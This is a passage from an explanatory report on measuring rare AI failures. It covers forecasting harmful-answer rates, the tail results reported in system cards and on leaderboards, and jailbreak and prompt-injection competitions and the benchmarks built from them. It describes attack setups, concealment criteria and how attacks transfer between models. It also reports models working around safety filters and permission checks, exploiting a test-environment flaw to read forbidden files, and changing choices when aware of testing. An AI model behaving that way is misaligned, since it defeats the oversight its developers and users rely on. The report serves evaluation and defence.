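Some industries set far stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that this target is met by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such an error.

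### Forecasting failures from the riskiest queries

The rule of three treats all clean trials alike, although some may have come much closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use these differences to forecast failures that a small test would probably miss. They point out that evaluations usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

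Rare failures can be measured by each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show some unwanted behaviour. A query that a model refuses almost every time might still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. If the model answers a million such queries once each, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that under fairly general conditions

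log(−log Q(n)) = c − d · log n

for large n, where c and d are constants. Plotted this way, the riskiest queries fall on a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in real use.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it falls by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. Sampling one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have shown no failures.

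To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries from each prompt and divided them into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for real use. They used each test set to predict the highest elicitation probability in a larger set. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the versions of both before later training.

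The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

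The direction of the error matters for safety because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so theirs tends to overestimate the risk.

A forecast of how often a rare failure occurs can be useful even if it may be wrong by a factor of ten, because a developer may not know whether to expect one harmful answer in a thousand or one in a billion. An error that large would make a forecast of accuracy useless, since two leading models might differ by a single point.

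The method's main weakness is that it relies on so few queries. Another test set would have a different top ten and could give a very different line, and even 1,000 queries may not reach the part of the tail where the line holds. The test queries must also resemble those in real use. In the misuse experiments, the simulated users didn't adapt their requests after a refusal, though a determined attacker would. Somebody also has to define the behaviour in advance, so the method can't predict a kind of failure that nobody thought to look for.

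The compute required depends on how the tester measures the elicitation probabilities. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated them from the probabilities the model assigned to a particular harmful answer or to a key word in it. This takes only one pass through the model per query, but a model could give the same instructions in other words. Sampling many answers and checking each for useful instructions measures the real risk more closely but takes much more compute. An outside evaluator who can see only a model's answers, not its probabilities, would have to use sampling.

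## How often do developers and leaderboards report tail results?

Developers mostly report their models' ordinary abilities as averages, but some give more detailed results for attacks. Anthropic now routinely publishes attack success rates for several different numbers of attempts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all grade at least some failures by severity. Developers report results for the worst group of inputs inconsistently, and a search of the three companies' latest release documents found neither pass^k nor CVaR.

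### What the newest system cards contain

Most of these figures appear in system cards, where developers report a model's test results at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, came out in September and is more than 200 pages long. Google published its account of Gemini 4 Argon in at least three places in October: a card listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, Dragan and Popa's (2026) blog post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

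| Result | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of repeated runs | Yes, on many tests | Not found | Not found |
| Error margins | On some tests | Not found | Not found |
| Pass^k | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Worst-group results | Partly: attacks by setting | Not found | Not found |
| Severity | For some incidents and attacks | For misaligned behaviour | For jailbreaks |
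| Attack success at several attempt budgets | Yes | Not found | Not found |

Tail results that the search didn't find may still have been published. For Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the only tail results found came from an outside tester.

### Many runs, one average

Anthropic often runs each task many times. It ran Fable 5.1 fifteen times on each of the 66 engineering and scientific tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and reported an average of 55.8%. For a set of physics problems, it averaged the results of 16 attempts at each problem.

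Because these runs include 15 attempts at every task, Anthropic could calculate pass^k for any k up to 15 without running the model again.

Anthropic gives a little more detail for Terminal-Bench-Science, a related set of 70 research tasks on which Fable 5.1 averaged 52.6%. A given model solves about two-thirds of these tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. This means failures aren't spread evenly across tasks, but Fable 5.1's pass^8 could still be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. It would be near the low end if the model solved most of the tasks in the 80%-or-higher group only 80% of the time, and near the high end if it always solved them.

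The same gap matters more for harmful requests. Anthropic gave its model 61 malicious coding requests, ten times each, without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. The model refused 90.3% of the time. It might have helped every time with about six requests and never with the rest, in which case someone who tried every request ten times would get help with about 10% of them. Or it might have helped with each request about one time in ten, in which case that person would get help with about 64%.

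Repetition can also apply to the grading. On DRACO, a test of research reports, Anthropic grades each response five times and averages the scores. This reduces noise from the language model that does the grading, but it doesn't measure whether the model under test would write an equally good report the next time.

FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark from the company Proximal, comes closer to describing the tail. It has 34 tasks on which the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours. Proximal runs each task five times and ranks models by their mean score. Anthropic also reports the share of runs that failed outright, which was 5% for Fable 5.1, 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for Claude Fable 5. With about 170 runs per model, the difference between 5% and 6% is about two runs, so a developer would need a much larger test to compete on this number.

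### Error margins that mean different things

Anthropic reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, despite similar numbers of runs. It attributes the larger error to the science tasks, which a model tends to solve either almost always or almost never.

The calculation may also differ. If all 990 of Fable 5.1's runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0 were independent, the standard error would be

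√(0.558 × 0.442 / 990) = 1.6 points

which matches the reported figure. But repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about new tasks. If the 66 tasks vary in difficulty as much as the science tasks do, the standard error for new tasks would be about four points. The smaller margin would then make the ranking look more certain than it is.

In several tables, Anthropic marks the best score in bold and notes that the marking ignores the margin of error. In a test with election-related conversations, for example, Mythos 5.1 scored 90% and Mythos 5 scored 93%, each with a margin of about five points. A reader who looks only for the bold figure would conclude that one model did better, although the difference is too small to show that.

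### The median campaign and the best biology report

The upper tail matters when testing whether a model can do something dangerous, because a malicious user can discard failed attempts and keep the best. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could run a political influence campaign on simulated social media. The model attempted each of two scenarios eight times at the highest difficulty, and Anthropic reported the median scores, 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Reporting the median rather than the best score made little difference here, since the median was already close to the maximum. On a harder test, the median could be low even if one campaign was very successful.

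Anthropic reported the upper tail in a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, the model's successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's statement that no report from the exercise had so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This maximum bears directly on what the most successful participants could do. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed its higher biology threshold, but wanted the company to state what score would have counted as crossing it.

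### Four ways to report prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material a model reads, such as an email or web page, to make the model act against its user. An attack success rate is the share of such attacks, or of the attacker's goals, that succeed under stated rules.

In early 2026 VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had disclosed about Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Only Anthropic gave separate rates for different settings, for different numbers of attempts, and with safeguards on and off. OpenAI gave benchmark scores, and Google described improvements over its earlier models. Promptfoo, an outside testing company, found that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded far more often over several turns of conversation than at its baseline. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent measurement.

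In the spring, VentureBeat repeated the exercise with newer models and added Meta. It found four formats that nobody could put on one scale:

| Developer | What it tested | Attacks | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | The model in four settings: tool use, coding, computer use and web browsing | Included attackers that adapt to the model's responses | Attack success rates, some at 1, 10 and 100 attempts and others at 1 and 200 |
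| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors, which link the model to outside services | Known attacks | One robustness score, where higher is better |
| Google, Gemini 3 | No published prompt-injection test | – | A statement that resistance had increased |
| Meta, Llama | Protective software that runs alongside the model | A public benchmark with 97 tasks | Attack success rates with and without the software |

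Google may have done testing without publishing a number, as it had earlier tested Gemini 2.5 against adaptive prompt injections. Meta's figures describe its protective software, so a company that uses a Llama model without that software can't rely on them.

A score that counts successes also makes large changes in the rate of a rare failure look small. OpenAI's robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, a drop of 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resists, successful attacks rose from 2 to 37 per 1,000, more than eighteen times as many.

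VentureBeat pointed out that Anthropic's disclosure made it look the worst of the four companies. The highest attack success rate Anthropic reported was 31.5% per attempt, against a browsing agent without safeguards, and the other three had published nothing comparable. VentureBeat's comparison shows that a buyer in the spring of 2026 could not have ranked the four by resistance to prompt injection. Because it is a journalistic comparison of four companies on one kind of attack, it doesn't establish how often AI developers in general report tail results.

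### What has changed since the spring

Anthropic has kept reporting results at several attempt budgets, but figures from successive cards can't be compared directly. Its May card gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security-testing company, while its September card used 1, 10 and 15 attempts on a different Gray Swan benchmark. The number of browsing environments fell from 129 to 110. For the first time, the September results also included requests that safety filters had passed to an older model. Gray Swan also found that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had let some models reason before answering.

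The September card comes closer to a common scale. Gray Swan ran the same set of 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios against models from several developers, and Anthropic published the results at all three budgets. The models include Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, although Gray Swan didn't test Qwen on computer use. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Anthropic's models ran with its standard filters, while Gray Swan, as Anthropic understands it, tested the others as their developers offer them to the public, with or without extra protection. But the attacks and budgets were the same, which was not true of any two disclosures in VentureBeat's spring comparison.

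Fable 5.2 followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and its system card again has a section on prompt injection. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon describes how Google evaluates the severity of jailbreaks, with separate parts on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological harm. The report goes further than the qualitative claim Google made for Gemini 3, but it concerns jailbreaks, and it remains unclear after a search whether Google now publishes a success rate for prompt injections.

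### What leaderboards show

Public leaderboards give most prominence to averages, though some now publish tail results separately.

| Leaderboard | Headline score | Tail results |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Rating fitted to votes | A separate index of unauthorised actions and false claims |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Average over five runs per task | Not found |
| τ²-Bench Airline | Average accuracy | Not found |
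| Princeton HAL | Accuracy | Separate scores for consistency, robustness and safety |

Princeton's leaderboard has gone furthest in reporting tail results, and its maintainers paused adding new models to concentrate on reliability. So buyers get more detail about the models it has tested but may not find the newest ones there.

For airline tasks, the τ²-bench leaderboard gives only average accuracies, which are less informative than the pass^1 to pass^4 scores listed on the original τ-bench leaderboard.

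Leaderboards and developers have been quicker to report cost than consistency. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, publishes the average cost per task alongside each model's score on its benchmark, and Anthropic plots scores against cost for at least four benchmarks. Cost per task is easy to record during an ordinary run, but measuring consistency takes repeated runs. The expense of repeated runs doesn't explain why developers that already do them don't report consistency.

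### Severity and rare events

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* safety overview reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a failure that happens once in 18,000 tasks. Few ordinary benchmarks could detect anything so rare. The ratio alone doesn't give the rate of flags, though, and the drop could easily be partly luck if the counts were as small as 20 and ten, but not if they were 2,000 and 1,000.

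Anthropic reports that its monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A rate just under that limit would produce nearly 1,000 cases in ten million completions. The figure counts only the cases the monitoring caught.

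Developers' own tests can miss such behaviour. An outside partner discovered that Fable 5.1 had used a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, and then found that Fable 5 had used the same flaw. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but acknowledged that its internal evaluations had not caught it. It also said its automated audit had thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together.

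Anthropic reported one audit result for Mythos 5.2 as the share of conversations with high scores, which an average would have hidden. A judge model scored each test conversation from 1 to 10 for whether Mythos internally recognised that it was in a test and let this affect a real choice. The share scoring 6 or higher was 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If awareness makes the model more careful, it will behave badly less often in tests than in real use.

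## How do jailbreak and prompt-injection competitions work?

In a jailbreak or prompt-injection competition, an organiser puts models online and pays people to make the models break their rules. Gray Swan, the security-testing company whose benchmarks appear in Anthropic's system cards, runs some of the largest competitions.

Competitions measure rare failures because contestants search for them deliberately rather than waiting for one to appear in a sample. A contestant can write an email meant to hijack an assistant, see how the model responds, and rewrite the email until it works. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards agency NIST, describes this ability to adapt as the main advantage over fixed tests, since real attackers also adapt to their target.

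Organisers usually report two results. One is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. This is a tail metric, because a single success is enough to count a scenario as broken. The other is the attack success rate, here the share of all attempts that succeeded. This is an average, but over inputs that people wrote to cause failures.

### From a hacker conference to cash prizes

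In August 2023, more than 2,000 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots from several companies misbehave. HackAPrompt, an online contest held the same year, collected more than 600,000 prompts aimed at three models.

Anthropic has used prizes to test a single defence, its classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers. It first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on a whole list of forbidden questions, but nobody found one. In a public challenge in February 2025, four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Most competitions have a much lower standard and count any success in any scenario.

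In Gray Swan's first competition, held in September and October 2024, 631 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 100,000 attempts to break 25 models (Gray Swan, 2024). The company's chief executive said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that some open Chinese models had failed within minutes and that skilled contestants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day.

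Those models were chatbots, but Gray Swan has since published detailed results from two competitions on agents. It ran the first, the Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, with the UK government's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. The second, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, lasted three weeks, and its results came out in March 2026.

### How the rules shape the result

Each scenario gives the agent a job and some tools, and gives the contestant a harm to bring about. In one scenario from 2025, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and contestants had to obtain the records of someone other than the current user. In another, the agent sold insulin under a legal price limit of $35 a vial, and contestants had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each. The organisers simulated the tools, so the attacks caused no real harm.

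The rules also specify what the attacker controls. In 2025, contestants could attack some agents by chatting with them and others by planting text in material the agents read. The 2026 competition allowed only planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a contestant filled one fixed slot, such as a comment in a product review, and the agent then had a single turn to respond.

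Contestants didn't know which models they were attacking. In 2026 the site gave each contestant a different set of random names for the models, so that no model would attract extra attacks because of its company's reputation or its place in the menu. Anonymity also lets developers enter models before release. But seven of the 22 models in the 2025 challenge stayed anonymous in the published results at their developers' request, so buyers couldn't use the results to judge them.

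Judging has to be quick because contestants need to know whether an attack worked. In its 2025 rules for the UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, Gray Swan promised instant verdicts from AI judges and let contestants appeal to human experts. In most 2026 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. The main criterion was concealment. An attack failed if the reply gave the user any sign that something had gone wrong.

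The choice of criteria can change the results a lot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the concealment test in about 53% of those, which gives its published success rate of 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed the concealment test in only 23.7% of the attempts where it took the harmful action. Without this test, Gemini's rate would have roughly doubled and Claude's would have roughly quadrupled, from 0.5% to about 2%.

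Half of the $171,800 prize pool in 2025 went to the people with the most successes, on leaderboards that counted only one success per model in each scenario. This gave contestants a reason to focus on the models and scenarios they had not yet broken. Another $45,000 was divided among contestants by number of successes, and $25,800 was for the first person to break a model in every scenario released in a given week. The organisers also set aside $10,000 for finding harmless requests that models refused, since a model could resist every attack by refusing everything.

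Afterwards, the organisers have to decide which successful attacks count as different. In 2026 they removed duplicates by comparing a digital fingerprint of each text, which catches exact copies but not copies with one word changed.

The challenge's sponsors were paying partly for attack data they could use to improve the models under test. In 2025, the sponsoring companies received all the attacks. In 2026, each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while the British and American government institutes received everything. The public got 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model that had failed against every closed model.

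### Results from the 2025 and 2026 competitions

| | Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 count in the model rates |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 3.5% | 3.2% |
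| Range across models | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

The similar overall rates don't mean that agents were equally secure in both years, because the 2026 competition used different models and scenarios, excluded direct chat attacks, and usually required concealment.

### The 2025 agent challenge

All 22 models in the 2025 challenge failed repeatedly in every scenario, so they could not be ranked by the share of scenarios in which they failed.

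According to Gray Swan (2025), the attack success rate ranged from 1.47% (about one in 68 attempts) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on to 6.49% (about one in 15) for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models were not necessarily safer. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was 2.58%, slightly worse than the 2.41% for the much smaller GPT-4o.

There were 968 combinations of 22 models and 44 scenarios. The top five contestants each broke exactly 924, so speed decided their order. The tie suggests that 924 was the maximum available, perhaps because two models joined late.

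*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher average success rate for the same competition, 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for planted ones. The paper divides successes by "user sessions", while Gray Swan divides them by chats, which may explain the difference. The choice of denominator can change the rate considerably. In the 2026 competition, contestants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

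Zou and colleagues also tried attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on many models, and models from the same company often shared weaknesses. One attack, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. A company that runs two agents on different models therefore can't assume that an attack that works on one will fail on the other.

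### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The 2026 competition showed clearer differences between models. Contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario those models faced, but broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37. Claude Opus 4.5 also had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, followed by two smaller Claude models at 1.0% and 1.3%. Scores on the science benchmark GPQA explained little of the difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on it, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%.

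Claude Opus 4.5's failures were concentrated in particular scenarios. If the 12,000 attempts had been spread evenly over the 37 scenarios, about 324 each, and every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attacks. Instead, 24 had none. Contestants may have neglected some of those scenarios, but a gap that large suggests that some were much harder to break. A buyer would want to know which ones but can't tell from the overall rate.

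For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. The success rate didn't fall as the competition went on, as it would have if contestants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses. More attempts would therefore probably have produced more successes, even against the most robust models. The steady rates also make it fairer to compare models that received different numbers of attempts.

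More successful attacks don't necessarily mean more weaknesses, because contestants could reuse an attack that had worked. Dziemian and colleagues link the steepest parts of some curves to the discovery of attacks that worked in many scenarios. They found 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, that together covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

Repetition can also mislead a developer who uses the attacks to improve a model. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282, and researchers trained one copy of a small model to resist each collection. They then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks. The most effective one hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The researchers think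 the larger collection contained many rewordings of the same few attacks. The test was small and involved no human contestants, but a fingerprint that catches only exact copies would also leave reworded attacks in competition data.

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models and found that attacks transferred mainly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that originally succeeded against Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attack developed against a strong model therefore threatens nearly all models, but an attacker who practises on a weak model may learn little about how to beat a strong one.

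### How attacks become a benchmark

A competition takes weeks and needs hundreds of people, so a developer can't hold one for every new version of a model. Replaying old attacks takes much less time and work. It also tests every model on the same attacks, whereas models in a competition each face different ones.

After the 2025 challenge, Zou and colleagues built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from the successful attacks. They filtered these with a stricter AI judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in total. The maximum would have been 4,840, so nearly every combination must have yielded five attacks that passed the judge.

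They then ran the attacks against 19 models. Models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini.

The benchmark from the second competition consists of the 2,679 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed. They took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so more attacks came from models that failed more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for 344 and Claude Opus 4.5 for only 44. Most of the benchmark therefore consists of attacks on weaker models, which rarely work on strong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of the whole set, and its failure rate would have been higher if the set had included more attacks that succeeded against robust models.

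Attackers also can't adapt to the model in a fixed benchmark. In the replay, about 67 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. At least half of the 44 attacks originally found on that model worked again, so roughly a third of the 67 must have been tailored to it. The benchmark has no attacks tailored to models released later. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, failed on 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may well be more robust, but part of the drop could be because nobody had tailored attacks to it.

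Developers may also train on the attacks. Zou and colleagues planned to keep ART's leaderboard private to stop developers from fitting models to known attacks, but they built it from data the sponsors already had. A model trained on those attacks could score well and still be vulnerable to new ones. Dziemian and colleagues hoped to refresh their benchmark every quarter with new competitions, which would help only if the new attacks differed from the old ones.

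Some attacks in a benchmark may have succeeded partly by luck. The 2026 competition ran each attack once, and many successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. An attack that works one time in five is still dangerous to a company whose agent reads it five times, but it will usually fail in a benchmark that replays it once.

### Reading the rates

In 2026, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and successes, so the success rates mostly measure what those 50 could do. Most models faced 130 to 160 different people, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of people a model faced and the success rate against it. This makes the ranking of models more credible than the rates, which might all have been higher with a different 50 people.

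Some comparisons between models are uneven. In 2025, contestants made about 119,000 attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 14,000 on OpenAI's o3, which joined near the end, when contestants had already learned what worked on other models. In 2026, three models could not process images, so they were not tested on the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer screen, where attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often, at a rate of 16.2%.

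The 2026 contestants knew more than most real attackers would. They could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, while a criminal who plants text on a web page usually has to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, but a more skilled attacker could exceed those rates under the same rules.

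Other rules made the contestants' job harder. They couldn't spread an attack over several turns and adjust it to the agent's responses. In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest on an AI email assistant, contestants couldn't read the assistant's replies. The grand-prize winner pointed out in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) that a real attacker would test on their own account first. The 2025 Gray Swan challenge also banned automation, so its rates don't cover automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red.

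The 2026 competition also ran the models under unusual conditions. The organisers asked developers to switch off the filters that normally surround their models, so a product with filters might resist more attacks. They also turned off reasoning in most models that have it. Kimi K2 failed on 35% of the replayed attacks without reasoning and 30% with it.

The prize money was also modest, averaging about $2.80 per successful attack in 2025 and $4.60 in 2026. Someone who could use the same attack to empty a company's bank account would have reason to try for much longer.

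Finally, the sponsors had a stake in the results. Anthropic proposed the 2026 competition and, with several other developers, helped design the scenarios. Its models came first. Anonymous models and a shared set of judges make deliberate favouritism difficult, but scenarios designed with a developer may resemble the ones it already trains on. The coding scenarios had the lowest success rate of the three types, at 2.5%. Dziemian and colleagues built them from real coding sessions and think they may resemble the models' safety training more closely than the other scenarios do.

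### Competitions later in 2026

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest competition so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI. Gray Swan released new scenarios every week until 2 November. It doesn't appear to have published the results yet. Security companies have begun to run their own contests, such as CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an online game with a $100,000 prize pool.

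Competitions may need larger prizes to keep the tests equally demanding. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The top contestant in the early competitions was a lawyer from Melbourne. If success rates fall in future rounds, it may be partly because fewer skilled people took part.

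Much of the most sensitive testing is private. Gray Swan also runs private competitions for developers, in which vetted contestants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models that lack their usual safeguards. The results become public only if the developer publishes them.

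## What does an attack success rate in a system card tell a reader?

Most readers judge how well a model resists attacks by the attack success rate (ASR) in its system card. This rate is usually an average over attacks or scenarios, so it can hide concentrated failures just as mean accuracy does. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of getting a prompt injection past Claude Fable 5.1. The chance was 4.1% when the model operated a computer screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools.

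### Counting attempts or counting scenarios

Like competitions, tests in system cards usually give the attacker several attempts at each scenario. Developers may report the share of attempts that succeed (the rate per attempt) or the share of scenarios with at least one success (the rate per scenario). They may also report the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over scenarios (the rate within k attempts).

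The rate within k attempts is pass@k with a successful attack counted as a pass. When k is the full number of attempts in the test, it equals the rate per scenario.

If an attacker makes K attempts at each scenario and a share r of all attempts succeeds, the share of scenarios with at least one success is between r and K × r, capped at 100%. It is lowest when the successes fall in as few scenarios as possible and highest when they are spread across as many as possible.

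The same success rate per attempt can correspond to very different numbers of vulnerable scenarios. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000. Those successes came from 13 scenarios, about a third of the total, but the rate would have been the same if they had all come from one scenario or had covered all 40.

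The 31.5% rate that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.8 as a browsing agent is also a rate per attempt. The attacker made ten attempts in each of 129 environments and succeeded at least once in 81 of them, or 63%. About half of the attempts in those 81 environments worked. With auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, one of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, which is 0.08% of attempts and 0.8% of environments. The same test of the same model therefore gives four different success rates, depending on whether one counts attempts or environments and whether auto mode is on.

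Counting successful attacks per attempt can rank models differently from counting them per scenario. In September's computer-use test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a separate scenario. Five succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore did better per attempt and Opus 5 did better per scenario, though the numbers are far too small to show a real difference on either measure.

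The relevant success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. An attacker who plants one instruction on a web page and never learns what happened makes a single attempt at each agent that reads it, while one who can keep writing to the same company's agent can make many. Even for a single attempt, the average may understate the danger, because a criminal would choose the attack that works best rather than a random one from a benchmark.

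### Why the rate rises more slowly than a simple calculation predicts

Claude Opus 4.5's results on the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which consists of attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 competition, show how much the attack success rate depends on the number of attempts allowed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100.

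The success rate for one attempt, 4.7%, is not enough to work out the rates for more attempts. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same chance p of success, gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Both are higher than the measured rates, and the measured rate for 100 attempts is only 63.0%. Working backwards from that 63.0% is also misleading, because it implies a chance of 1.0% per attempt, about a fifth of the measured one.

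The calculation fails because scenarios differ in difficulty, which lowers the rate within k attempts just as it lowers pass@k. The correct formula averages over scenarios, each with its own p:

1 − average of (1 − p)^k

All three published figures are close to what we would expect if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%.

| Attempts | Published rate | Every scenario equally hard | 37% of scenarios unbreakable |
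|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The fit doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios are safe. If each attempt at those scenarios had a one in 10,000 chance of success, the success rate within 100 attempts would be only 0.4 percentage points higher, but after 10,000 attempts the attacker would have succeeded in about 86% of all scenarios. A test limited to 100 attempts can't distinguish these two cases, so its results are of little use for estimating how often an attacker who can automate thousands of attempts would succeed.

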